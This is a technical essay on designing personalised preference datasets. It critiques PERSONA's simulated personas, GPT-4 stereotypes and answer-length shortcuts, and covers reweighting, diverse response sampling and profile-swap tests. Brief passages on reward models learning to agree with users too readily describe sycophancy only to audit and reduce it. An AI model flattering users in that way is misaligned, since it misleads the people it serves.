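The prompts come from the openings of PRISM's 8,011 conversations. Castricato and colleagues dropped prompts with no question mark or fewer than five words, then asked GPT-4 which of the rest were controversial enough to divide opinion. They kept 3,868 prompts, 3,000 for training and 868 held out for testing. They randomly assigned each persona 150 training prompts and 50 test prompts.

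For every pairing of a persona and a prompt, GPT-4 produced two answers:

1. It answered the prompt without seeing the persona. The researchers treat this answer as suited to a "representative" user.
2. It read the persona and criticised the answer from that person's point of view.
3. It revised the answer in light of the criticism. The instructions told it to be subtle, to mention none of the persona's attributes, and to make the new answer shorter than the old one.

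The dataset then records the revised answer as the one the persona prefers. No persona, real or simulated, makes a choice at this stage.

Each persona has 100 training pairs and 100 test pairs, for a total of 158,600 of each and 317,200 overall. Half of the test pairs use prompts that appear in training with other personas but not with that one, and half use held-out prompts. Neither half tests how a model performs for a new person, since that would require holding out whole personas. The paper's conclusion does mention 1,000 training personas and 568 test personas, but these add up to 1,568, not the dataset's 1,586.

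### What independence changes

Independent sampling of the prompt x and the profile u means that

p(x, u) = p(x) p(u).

Each training prompt is paired with about 79 personas (1,586 × 150 / 3,000), about 53 of them in training pairs and the rest in test pairs.

| | PRISM | PERSONA |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the answers to a prompt | The person who wrote it | About 79 random personas |
| Women's share of the judges on gender and LGBTQ+ prompts | 59%, though women are 48% of participants | Women's share of all personas, on average |
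| Judges per prompt from a group that makes up 5% of people | None or one | About 4 |
| Mutual information between topic and profile | Above zero | Zero, apart from chance |

The balance is less exact for very small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the personas has about 16 members, each with a 5% chance of receiving any particular training prompt, so the probability that none of them receives it is 0.95^16, or 44%. On a topic with 50 training prompts, the group would still supply about 40 pairs, enough to estimate a strong preference on the topic as a whole, though not on a single question.

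Sampling profiles and prompts independently also improves the test set. The test score on gun laws then reflects how well the model serves a cross-section of personas, so a model that neglects personas who rarely raise the subject would score lower.

Castricato and colleagues did not compare models trained on correlated and independent draws of profiles and prompts, so whether sampling them independently prevents superficial alignment remains untested.

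### Checks on the simulated preferences

The labeling rests on the assumption that a persona always prefers the answer revised for it. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two answers, it picked the revised one 96% of the time. If that rate holds across the dataset, about 12,700 of the 317,200 labels would differ from GPT-4's choice, which is a tolerable amount of noise.

A high rate of choosing the revised answer is weaker evidence of persona-specific preferences than it seems, because GPT-4 was judging its own revisions. It might have chosen the same answer while playing a different persona, or none, since a second draft written after criticism may be better regardless of persona. Showing the evaluator each pair with the wrong persona would test this. If the revised answer still won 90% of the time, the persona would explain very little of the preference.

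The researchers also compared models with people. They recruited 80 participants, assigned four to each of 20 personas, and asked them to choose the answers that their persona would prefer to ten questions. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. GPT-4's values mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8. With two equally common options, p_e is 0.5, so these values correspond to agreement on eight or nine questions out of ten. Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people more closely still, although GPT-4 wrote and judged the dataset.

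The participants, like GPT-4, were imitating the personas. A 25-year-old who plays a retired woman from the Philippines draws on her own idea of such a person, and GPT-4 learned from text by people with similar ideas. Agreement between the participants and GPT-4 shows that GPT-4 imitates the personas as people expect. It is much weaker evidence that retired women from the Philippines would choose the same answers, and the study made no comparison with people who fit the profiles.

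A third result comes from PERSONA Bench, the test that accompanies the dataset. A model writes an answer, and an evaluator with access to the persona decides whether the answer needs revision to suit that person. Models that did not receive the persona passed about 5% of the time, almost regardless of their size, so the evaluator seldom accepts a generic answer. This rate isn't worse than guessing, because the task isn't a choice between two options.

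This makes it reasonably hard for a model to do well on PERSONA Bench by inferring opinions from topics, since a model that gave everyone the same answer on gun laws would presumably fail for most personas. But the 5% figure comes from models that weren't trained on PERSONA. It also depends on an evaluator that looks for room for improvement, and a real person might have been content with many of the answers it rejected.

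### What independent sampling leaves in place

Drawing the prompt and the profile separately does nothing to the correlations within a profile. The 33 attributes keep their joint distribution:

p(x, u) = p(x) p(u₁, u₂, …, u₃₃).

Suppose 80% of the personas in some occupation are Republicans. A reward model could learn to favour conservative answers for that occupation and give little weight to the stated political views, which would serve the other 20% badly. This is the same kind of shortcut as the one from topics, with occupation in place of the topic and political views in place of the user.

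Drawing each attribute separately would remove these correlations but produce many impossible people, such as eight-year-old veterans. A better safeguard is to test the model on personas with unusual combinations of attributes. GPT-4's consistency check may have removed some of these personas, if some of the 8.5% of profiles it rejected were unlikely rather than impossible. The census doesn't cover religion or party, so any correlation between those and the other attributes is only as accurate as the procedure that added them.

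PRISM's participants still determine which topics appear, even though they no longer judge the answers. PRISM's instructions had already led to many controversial conversations, and the GPT-4 filter selected for controversy again. The personas are all American, but some of them may be judging answers about Scottish independence. Random assignment gives every group equal influence on each question, but the questions still come from PRISM's participants, so a subject that matters to a group missing from PRISM may not appear.

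The most serious remaining problem is that GPT-4's stereotypes about people can enter the dataset. GPT-4 checked the profiles, wrote parts of them, selected the prompts, answered them, revised the answers and evaluated the result. If it associates older people with opposition to immigration, it will revise answers for older personas in that direction, and the dataset will record those answers as preferred. A reward model trained on the dataset would then learn the stereotype as if it were a fact about older users.

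Sampling prompts and profiles independently does not keep stereotypes out of the data, because they enter through the answers. A model could then show something very like superficial alignment by matching a user's demographics to the opinions GPT-4 associates with those demographics. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may perpetuate stereotypes and that GPT-4 may play underrepresented groups less well.

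### The revised answer always wins

In the two-group example, everybody compared the same two responses and the groups disagreed about which was better. In PERSONA, each persona instead compares a generic answer with one revised for that persona, and the revised answer is always labelled as better. A reward model could therefore fit the training data by recognising revised text, without using the profile or even the topic.

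Answer length could make PERSONA's labels easy to predict without the profiles. GPT-4 is instructed to use fewer tokens (words and fragments of words) in the revision than in the original, and the criticism prompt includes the statement that the persona hates long suggestions. If GPT-4 usually followed these prompts, choosing the shorter answer would predict most of the labels. This is an inference from the design, since no published study seems to have tested a reward model trained on PERSONA without the profiles.

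Experiments with similar data are consistent with the inference. In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on ordinary pairs labelled for helpfulness and 10,000 pairs in which the answer written with a persona always beat the one without. They tested the models on pairs that nine people had judged. In the easy pairs, the losing answer was generic or didn't fit the persona. In the hard pairs, the two answers differed only slightly in personalisation. The table gives accuracy in percent on questions written for a specific persona.

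| Model | Easy: helpfulness data only | Easy: persona pairs added | Hard: helpfulness data only | Hard: persona pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.6 | 85.9 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.6 | 88.7 | 62.7 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 71.7 | 88.5 | 57.3 | 61.0 |

The persona pairs improved accuracy by 17 to 52 percentage points on easy cases but by only 2 to 4 on hard ones. A model would show this pattern if it had learned to recognise personalised writing but not to check whom it suited, or if it had learned to use the persona crudely. The hard pairs were also difficult for the large models tested, the best of which scored about 71% on them. Swapping the personas at test time would distinguish between these explanations.

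The style that distinguishes preferred answers may also differ between datasets. In 84% of the easy pairs on persona-specific questions, an existing reward model rated the preferred answer as more verbose, whereas PERSONA's instructions favor less verbose answers. A reward model that learned style from one dataset might do worse than chance on the other.

*Personalized RewardBench* offers a less extreme case. Its losing answers are designed to avoid what the user wanted, and the best model identified the winners 76% of the time without the user's profile. Classifiers based only on style reached at most 65%. Differences in general quality probably helped the models, because human raters also scored the losing answers lower on helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0). A model can therefore score fairly high on a test meant to measure personalisation without any information about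 the user.

PERSONA's design offers a possible remedy. About 79 personas share each training prompt, so researchers could compare an answer revised for one persona with one revised for another. Both would be revised text of similar length, so the profile would be the only way to tell which answer should be preferred.

Such pairs would also let researchers compare the sampling methods, which the paper does not do. If two groups each had 40 personas on a prompt, researchers could keep all 40 from the first group and four or five from the second, so that the first group supplied 90% of the labels. A control dataset of the same size would keep about 22 from each. Training one model on each dataset and testing both on the second group would measure how much harm the correlation does.

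### Unlikely pairings and real use

Random draws produce pairings that would hardly ever occur in conversation. The ten-year-old's profile describes her as "too young to have political views", yet GPT-4 classified all 200 of her prompts as controversial. If one of them is about abortion law, GPT-4 has to invent her preference, and the resulting label has the same weight in the dataset as any other.

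Filtering out pairings that make no sense brings back some of the correlation, because the filter depends on both the profile and the prompt. The filter should therefore exclude a pairing only when the person could not have a preference, not when they would merely be unlikely to ask. An older man who never asks about job interviews may still know what advice he would want, and the shortcut would harm users like him if they did ask.

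Other datasets match questions to people. Tao and colleagues selected general questions to fit each persona's occupation, background or personality, and generated others from the persona's inferred interests. They discarded unnatural questions, such as how gardening knowledge might improve software architecture. *Drift* (2025) likewise picks related questions for each of its ten personas. Matching makes the users more believable but recreates the correlation that PERSONA avoids.

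*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies, including PERSONA, that use personas with language models, and found that the experiments seldom resembled real populations and real use. Only 35% of the studies discussed whether their personas were representative. The review notes that tabular profiles like PERSONA's make experiments easier to control but may be less realistic than narrative descriptions.

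The objection that independent sampling is unrealistic is strongest when the model won't receive a profile. In real conversations, the topic and wording of a prompt are evidence about the user. Someone who asks why abortion is still legal has probably revealed an opinion, but PERSONA assigns that question to supporters and opponents of abortion in proportion to their numbers. A model trained on such data could learn to ignore this evidence.

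The case for sampling profiles and prompts independently is stronger when the model receives a profile. Independent sampling pairs each kind of prompt with a range of profiles, which realistic data may not do, and a developer who knows how people use the product can reweight the pairs to match that use. A developer can reasonably train on independent pairs and also report results on a realistic mix.

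### Attributes with no bearing on the prompt

When profiles and prompts are paired at random, most of a profile is likely to be irrelevant to the prompt. For example, a persona's health insurance and habit of humming have little to do with whether God exists. PERSONA nevertheless labels the revised answer as better every time, which could train a model to adjust its answers to the user even when the user would see no reason for it.

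In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) measured how often people consider such information relevant. They extracted attributes of 47 real users from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and paired them with 41 prompts from LIMA. Three annotators and five language models then labeled 3,969 attribute-prompt pairs by whether the attribute should affect the answer.

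Each annotator marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. One small model, for example, marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. The models agreed with one another (average kappa 0.60) more than the annotators did (0.43), but agreement between models and annotators was only 0.30. Agreement among several models therefore doesn't prove that people would agree with them.

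The 20% figure is probably too high for random pairings, because the researchers had already excluded user-prompt pairs for which a language model found fewer than two potentially relevant attributes. On the other hand, LIMA's prompts are mostly ordinary requests, whereas PERSONA's were chosen because they divide people. Political views matter more to a question about gun laws than to most requests for practical help.

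Zhang and colleagues next gave five models only the attributes that most annotators had marked as relevant, and asked for personalised answers. The annotators rated 54.6% of these answers as no better than a generic one. Language models acting as judges gave higher ratings than people, and even the best judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with people's ratings.

That result contrasts sharply with PERSONA's, where the evaluator preferred the revised answer in 96% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Zhang and colleagues allowed ties and used different prompts and models. Their annotators were also judging on behalf of other people, and the users themselves might have appreciated the personalisation more. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that tailoring an answer nearly always improves it, and to distrust a language model's judgement that it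 does.

PERSONA's instruction to be subtle should prevent answers that begin by announcing the user's hobbies. But Zhang and colleagues found that people rated answers almost the same with and without such explicit mentions, so hiding the attribute doesn't make an unnecessary adjustment useful.

Selecting the relevant attributes first seems to work better. On PERSONA Bench, every model did best when it first summarised the parts of the persona that mattered to the question. The summaries most often left out age and lifestyle. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that adding users' raw histories made standard reward models less accurate. Having a separate model first turn the history into criteria for the current question restored the lost accuracy and often improved on the original score.

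People's judgements can also be used to train a model to select relevant attributes. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to train a small Qwen model, and the share of its selected attributes that people considered relevant rose from 27% to 61%. The share of relevant attributes it found fell from 94% to 67%, because before training it had selected attributes almost indiscriminately.

The labelling rule is more at fault here than the random sampling. If the generic answer could win or tie, pairings with irrelevant attributes would be valuable, because a model could learn from them when not to personalize an answer. A dataset that matches every question to the user's interests has few such examples.

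### Whose preferences should count

Some people would object to independent sampling even if the personas were perfect. People who raise a topic often do so because it affects them, and random assignment reduces their influence. For example, it would cut non-binary participants' share of the judgements on PRISM's gender and LGBTQ+ prompts from 4.9% to 1.4%.

Suppose an indigenous group makes up 3% of a population and writes 30% of the prompts about its treaties with the government. For one of these prompts, 90% of the group and 40% of everyone else prefer response 1. If each group is weighted by its share of the prompts, overall support for response 1 is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%, and a single model learns to prefer it. If each group is weighted by its share of the population, support falls to 41.5%, and the model learns to prefer response 2.

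A defender of random assignment can reply that how often a group asks about a topic is a poor measure of its stake in it, because the rate also depends on the group's access to chatbots, its free time and whom the researchers recruited. The people who ask most about gun laws may be enthusiasts, while people who have lost relatives to shootings may avoid the subject. Children have a large stake in education policy but seldom ask about it. The critic can answer that population shares are no better, since they give the group with the treaties almost no say in how a model describes them.

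Both sides could accept every number in the example and still disagree about whether a model's answer should satisfy as many people as possible or those with the most to lose. A sampling rule puts one of these views into practice but can't show which is right. Batzner and colleagues quote a warning from a 2022 paper by Talat and co-authors about aggregation in which "the average view is implicitly identified with moral correctness". That mistake is easy to make with independent sampling because its average looks neutral.

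The dispute matters less for a personalised model, which can learn the indigenous group's preferences without overriding anyone else's. It still matters when the model knows nothing about the user and has to use a default.

### How later work has used PERSONA

Researchers have mostly used PERSONA as a method for producing preferences at scale. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) followed its protocol to add simulated judgements to PRISM, giving each prompt preferences from 50 users. The study seems to have kept PRISM's original answers. If so, many users judged the same responses and could disagree about them, which avoids the problem of the revised answer always winning.

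According to the same study, PERSONA demonstrated a high correlation with human preferences. This claim overstates the evidence, because the people in PERSONA's experiment were playing assigned roles rather than expressing their own preferences.

*PLURAL* (2026) tested whether simulated preferences improve when survey responses guide them. It generated one set of preference pairs from values surveys and another from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented personas, and used each to train Llama 3.1 8B to reflect values in India. Both sets improved the model, and the survey-based set improved it more.

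This supports the suspicion that language models are an imperfect guide to what the members of a population value, though the comparison covers only one country. The comparison is also an indirect test of PERSONA, which falls between the two approaches because its demographics come from a survey of real people but its preferences come from GPT-4. Asking survey respondents for their views on the prompts' topics would make the preferences less dependent on GPT-4, and the researchers could still assign the prompts at random.

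## Other dataset choices and what they teach

PERSONA broke the link between users and topics by simulating the users, but researchers can also break it by having real people judge prompts they did not write. Researchers can choose which questions to include, how much each label counts and which responses people see, but these choices can create new shortcuts.

### Giving many people the same prompt

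The most thorough way to separate topics from people is to have every rater judge every item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) did this with chatbot conversations in which people had tried to provoke unsafe answers. In the smaller of its two parts, 123 US raters each judged the safety of all 350 conversations. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label.

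Every remaining rater judged every conversation, so knowing a conversation's topic doesn't help predict who rated it. Removing raters doesn't change this, but it does affect whose standards the labels reflect. The researchers had aimed for equal numbers in three age groups, but 49 of the remaining 104 raters were in the youngest group. A single model trained on these labels would give young people's judgements the same extra weight on every topic.

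This design took 43,050 judgements to cover 350 conversations. With the typical four raters per conversation, the same number of judgements would have covered more than 10,000. A reward model has to score prompts it has never seen, so it would probably learn more from the larger set. Each label also concerns the safety of a single conversation, so the labels can show whether groups judge safety differently but not which of two responses each group prefers.

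Meta's Community Alignment dataset is a compromise between assigning prompts and letting annotators choose their own, with some conversations started each way. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, whereas PRISM and HH-RLHF have one annotator per prompt.

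Those 2,582 prompts account for at least 25,820 comparisons, or 11% of the dataset. Much of the rest could contain the same correlation as PRISM, because annotators wrote every prompt after the first in each conversation. Two people who start with the same question about raising children may then ask about different topics, such as religion and school fees. A developer can avoid the correlation by using only the opening turns of conversations that begin with shared prompts.

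Ten annotators per prompt is also too few to represent small groups reliably. If annotators are assigned at random, a group making up 5% of them has a 60% chance of being absent from a given prompt, compared with 0.5% if each prompt has 104 annotators. The group would still supply about 1,300 labels across all 2,582 prompts.

### Questions for one persona and questions that divide them

A dataset in which everyone judges the same prompts may leave out what people want to ask. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) includes both shared and personal questions. Its 50 personas are based on famous people who differ on 11 subjects, such as diet and politics. GPT-4 wrote 100 personal questions for each persona, reflecting that person's background and interests. It also wrote 100 divergent questions for each subject. All the personas chosen for that subject share these questions but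 should want different answers.

The model Zephyr 7B answered the questions without any information about the personas. For each question, the researchers kept four varied responses that an ordinary reward model rated about equally, and GPT-4 picked the one each persona would prefer. On divergent questions, the response one persona prefers can therefore be one that another rejects. This avoids the problem in PERSONA, where the revised answer is always the preferred one.

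Tang and colleagues then trained a separate model on the preferences of each of ten personas and tested it on the others. They found that these models got better at predicting the other personas' preferences on personal questions but not on divergent ones. They concluded that personal questions are correlated with the preferred responses. A model could therefore do well on personal questions without knowing anything about the persona.

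Another possible explanation is that the models learned GPT-4's general preferences, since GPT-4 chose the preferred response for every persona. That would help more on personal questions than on divergent ones, where the personas' preferences conflict. Under either explanation, the score on personal questions exaggerates how well a model personalises, so researchers should report the two scores separately.

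The difference also affects which method looks best. When Tang and colleagues trained one model on many personas, representing each persona as a list of numbers worked well on personal questions but poorly on divergent ones. Short written descriptions, which GPT-4 inferred from a few of the persona's preferences, worked better on divergent questions, even for personas outside the training set. In a test with one question of each kind per persona, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers with these descriptions to those without them 68% of the time. However, GPT-4 had also written the questions and labelled the preferences.

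*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* trains models only on questions that divide groups. It starts with 1,065 survey questions and, for each demographic attribute, drops those on which all the groups have the same most common answer. This leaves 939 questions for comparing Democrats with Republicans but only 450 for comparing men with women. The gender figure suggests that a model that learned only men's most common answers would also give women's most common answers on most of the original questions. Men and women may still differ in how many of them give those answers, but for these questions the worry in *PERSONA* is much more serious for politics than for gender.

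Dropping questions on which groups agree makes training more efficient, but it also removes examples that could teach a personalised model when not to change its answer. Some of these questions should therefore stay in the dataset. A mixed set also covers only the disagreements its makers thought of, which in *WikiPersonas* means 11 subjects.

### Reweighting existing data

A developer who can't collect new data can give more weight to labels from groups that rarely raise a topic. The weight for group g on topic t is

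w(g, t) = p(g) / p(g | t),

where p(g) is the group's share of the population and p(g | t) is its share of the labels on the topic. This is the reciprocal of the over-representation factor.

In the invented example, groups A and B are the same size, but A supplies 90% of the labels. A's labels get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and B's get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted share of labels favouring response 1 is then

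0.9 × 0.56 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.3 = 0.55,

the same as with random assignment.

The average is now right for a population with equal numbers of A and B, but it is less precise because half of it depends on a tenth of the labels. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

With 1,000 comparisons, the weights sum to 900 × 0.56 + 100 × 5 = 1,000, and their squares sum to 900 × 0.31 + 100 × 25, or about 2,778. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,778 = 360, so the 1,000 comparisons estimate the population's average preference about as precisely as 360 equally weighted ones. If A supplied 99% of the labels, the effective sample size would be 40.

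Some developers might cap the weights to make the estimate less noisy. A cap of 3 raises the effective sample size to about 540, but it also biases the estimate towards group A, moving it from 55% back to 61%.

Reweighting fails when a group-topic pairing is absent from the data. If B supplies no labels on the topic, p(g | t) is zero for B and its weight is undefined. All the labels come from A, so the estimate is 80% however they are weighted. Adversarial training has the same limit, and it failed in the HH-RLHF experiment when the correlation was perfect.

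For a personalised model, the weights also strengthen the incentive to use the profile. In the invented example, they raise the saving from 0.051 to 0.133 nats per label, as random assignment would. But they add no information about B, because they only make the same 100 labels count for more. A large network may memorise those labels instead of learning what B prefers, as the base model in the HH-RLHF experiment seems to have done even without extra weight.

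The developer also has to choose the topics, and broad ones can hide a correlation. For example, older and younger people might each supply half of the labels on travel, so that all the weights are 1, even though older people write nearly all the prompts about cruises and younger people nearly all those about hostels. Narrower topics would correct this but leave fewer labels in each category and produce more extreme weights. Even with perfect topics, reweighting can't correct for unrecorded differences between the patients who ask about cardiology and those who don't.

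Reweighting can also target shortcuts unrelated to demographics. To keep models from learning to agree with users too readily, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data by whether the user's claim is valid, how open the user is to disagreement, and what the claim is about. Developers could then reweight the parts in which annotators reward unwarranted agreement.

### Offering responses that people disagree about

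Even a dataset with a perfect balance of people and topics can't reveal a disagreement if the responses don't differ on the point in dispute. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If a model offers only secular answers, people can't show which kind they prefer.

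The Bradley-Terry formula makes this precise. Suppose that user u's reward for a response is

r(x, y, u) = q(y) + w_u F(y),

where q is the quality that everyone recognises, F is 1 for a religious answer and 0 for a secular one, and w_u is how much the user likes religious answers. The probability that the user prefers y to y′ is

sigmoid(q(y) − q(y′) + w_u [F(y) − F(y′)]).

If both answers are secular, the term in square brackets is zero and w_u has no effect. A religious user with w_u = 2 and a secular user with w_u = −2 would then choose each answer with the same probability, and adding more users, prompts or labels with only secular answers would not reveal the difference. If one answer is religious and the two are equally good, the religious user picks the religious answer 88% of the time and the secular user picks it 12% of the time.

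The developer may not notice that anything is missing, because annotators from different groups would choose similarly, which looks like evidence that they agree. A personalised model trained on these labels would learn to ignore the user's profile, which fits the training data but is wrong when a user wants a religious answer.

#### How little ordinary responses vary

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, showing each person 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing. Participants chose among four responses: an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B, a balanced answer, and two answers that reflected opposite values.

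The analysis used two value dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. In every country, people's choices varied widely on both dimensions.

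The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. Their English responses almost always leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the range the models covered. The main analysis left out cases where participants chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it may underestimate how many people are content with what models normally say. The researchers also relied on GPT-4o to classify the models' responses, and it matched their own labels 80% to 91% of the time.

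Preference datasets usually contain responses drawn separately from one or more models. When the researchers drew four responses separately from a model, at least one was traditional 15% of the time and at least one was survival-oriented 30% of the time, averaged across models. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably make the values more varied. Two responses can have very different wording but express the same values.

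Asking for all four responses at once worked much better. Zhang and colleagues told the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented response to 53%. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

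#### The effect on training

To see whether the greater variety helps models learn, the researchers made three versions of a preference dataset with PRISM's prompts. The first had ordinary responses from Llama 3.3 70B, the second had PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third had varied responses that Llama generated together. For each of the four values, GPT-4o labelled the response that fitted it better. The researchers then used the labels to steer two Llama models by four methods:

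- Prompt steering puts ten example prompts and their preferred responses in the model's instructions.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred responses.
- Direct preference optimisation trains it to favour the preferred response over the rejected one.
- Group relative policy optimisation has the model write new responses and rewards those that GPT-4o judges to fit the value better than a response in the dataset.

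None of the methods worked well with separately drawn responses. Models fine-tuned on them expressed the chosen value better than the original model about half the time, as expected by chance. With the varied responses, this rose to about 70–90%. Prompt steering also improved. One model asked for varied responses was more useful than 21 models answering separately, so a developer can't get the same benefit by adding more models.

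The varied responses helped even with secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured. When nearly every response is secular, choosing the more secular one teaches the model little about how secular answers differ from religious ones.

GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the trained models, so the win rates may partly reflect features that GPT-4o associates with a value. The comparison between datasets is more convincing, because the same judge assessed all of them. The experiment gave each model one value to learn, so it shows that varied responses make a preference learnable, but not that a personalised model would match each person to the right preference.

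The benefits of varied responses and balanced raters multiply. Suppose a group supplies 10% of the 1,000 labels on a topic, and 15% of the response sets contain a traditional answer. Only about 15 labels then show how the group feels about traditional answers. Varying the responses so that 60% of the sets contain a traditional answer would raise this to about 60. Randomly assigning topics to raters from two equal groups would instead raise it to about 75, because each group would supply about half the labels. Doing both would give about 300.

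Community Alignment uses this method for the first turn of each conversation, with three responses generated together and a fourth that is an ordinary Llama answer. But the method may create a new shortcut. If the model writes traditional answers in a formal tone and secular ones in a casual tone, a reward model could learn that religious users like formality. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons, which may help separate preferences for values from preferences for tone.

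### How the question and the judge shape the labels

Annotators' instructions can also affect what a dataset seems to show about their preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often the preferred response validated the user more than the other response did with how often it validated the user less. "More" was more frequent than "less" by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

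Community Alignment's difference is small partly because 70% of its pairs were tied, against 40% in HH-RLHF and 52% in Chatbot Arena. Excluding ties, the more validating response won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, so ties explain only part of the contrast. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's voters pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values. The datasets also differ in countries, languages and subject matter, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

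Combining datasets can confound user demographics with the way labels were collected. If most of the American labels came from Chatbot Arena and most of the Indian ones from Community Alignment, a personalised model might learn that Americans like to hear that they are right, when the difference could come entirely from the collection methods. Balancing the topics wouldn't remove this confounder, but having people from both countries label data under the same instructions would.

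#### Simulated preferences in FSPO

Simulated users need different safeguards. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to infer what a user wants from a few of that user's earlier choices, without needing a demographic profile. The training data came from simulated users, including 1,500 personas that varied in age, gender and location. Some questions were ones anyone might ask, while others were specific to a trait, such as an older person's question about retirement.

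The specific questions bring back a correlation between topic and demographics, while the general ones let different personas disagree about the same thing. Singh and colleagues say the training data need enough structure to rule out shortcuts. They also checked how much each pair of users disagreed and regenerated the data when the disagreement was too high, because a model can't apply what it learns from one user to another if the two have nothing in common.

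To make the responses more varied, the researchers had a language model list several viewpoints on a question and then write an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, one viewpoint might favour online videos and another a class. A language model then chose the answer each persona would prefer. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs where the order changed its choice.

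Singh and colleagues also dealt with profiles that say nothing relevant to the question. If a persona's description doesn't mention food, a judge may prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and steakhouses in the next. In such cases, they had GPT-4o pick a preference at random and add it to the description, so that later judgements would be consistent. The average entropy of the label fell from 0.64 nats (the entropy of a 66–34 split) to 0.13 nats (that of a 97–3 split).

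An even split would have an entropy of 0.69, so the first figure shows that the original descriptions did little to determine the preferences. The random choice may also reduce stereotyping, because a judge no longer has to guess from a persona's age or country whether it likes steak. However, language models are bad at choosing randomly, and GPT-4o may have picked the stereotypical preference more often than not. The refined personas are also probably more consistent than real people.

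#### Results with real users

Singh and colleagues tested the model on 50 people recruited online, using 11 questions. Participants first chose between pairs of responses, and the model used these choices to personalise its later answers. Participants preferred its answers to those of the original Llama model 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on the varied responses 72% of the time.

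This is good evidence that training on simulated preferences can produce answers real people like, but weaker evidence that personalisation was the reason. In tests with simulated users, the personalised model beat the original 82.6% of the time. A version that seems to have had the same kind of preference training, but without the user's earlier choices, beat the original 72.4% of the time. More than two thirds of the improvement over 50% may therefore have come from generally better answers. The study with real users would have been more informative if some answers had been personalised using another participant's choices.

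The researchers also concentrated on recommendations, such as where to travel, and avoided questions about values. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether the method would keep a model from giving everyone the majority group's opinion on abortion.

### Testing without the profile

Personalized RewardBench shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has learned from the user or from something else. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user and has its own criteria for a good answer. The best reward models still picked the right response about 70% to 75% of the time without any information about the user.

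*Personalized RewardBench* argues that these models are recognising general quality rather than exploiting a shortcut. In one of its examples, a user's criteria include communicating with a supervisor. The preferred response recommends a structured conversation, and the rejected one turns to technical matters. Nearly anyone with that problem would want the first answer, so a reward model can choose it without any information about the user.

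When Gemini 3 Flash also received the user's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. The paper attributes the remaining gap of more than 20 points to preferences that are truly personal. That probably overstates their role, because the criteria nearly reveal the answer. Gemini had used them to write the responses, and the preferred responses share many more words with them than the rejected ones do. The result shows that the labels are consistent, but not that a model could infer the criteria from a user's history.

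The argument also leaves open whether the models use the topic to guess what a user wants. A question about a difficult supervisor suggests what people who ask such questions usually want, and a model could rely on that instead of general quality. The benchmark's checks on style and paraphrasing can't rule this out. Each question comes from only one user, so researchers can't compare users who asked the same thing but wanted different answers.

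#### The profile-removal test

A profile-removal test compares a model's accuracy with and without the profile. In the invented example, removing the profile would lower the accuracy of even a model that used it perfectly by only 4 percentage points on correlated data, compared with 20 on independent data. A small drop therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the profile. The test is much more informative on independent data or mismatched cases.

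A model that has always received a profile may also behave oddly when the profile is blank, so a fairer test is to train a second model without profiles. *Personalized RewardBench* reports such comparisons for five methods in three subject areas. Including the profile improved accuracy in 12 of the 15 cases when the starting model was Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 5 when it was the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

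These results don't show that profiles are useless to the smaller model. The training data came from Chatbot Arena, which has no user profiles, so a language model wrote a summary of each user from the questions they had asked. This is a reasonable substitute, but it makes the profile depend on the user's topics. Someone who has asked ten questions about programming will have a profile about programming and will probably ask about it again, so the profile may add little to what the prompt already reveals.

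#### The profile-swap test

A profile-swap test keeps the prompt and both responses and replaces one user's profile with another's. For users a and b, it measures

S = [r(x, y, a) − r(x, y′, a)] − [r(x, y, b) − r(x, y′, b)].

Subtracting one gap from the other cancels any fixed bonus the model gives to a profile. In the invented example, S should be 1.39 − (−0.85) = 2.24. A model that ignores the profile has an S of zero, whether the data are correlated or independent.

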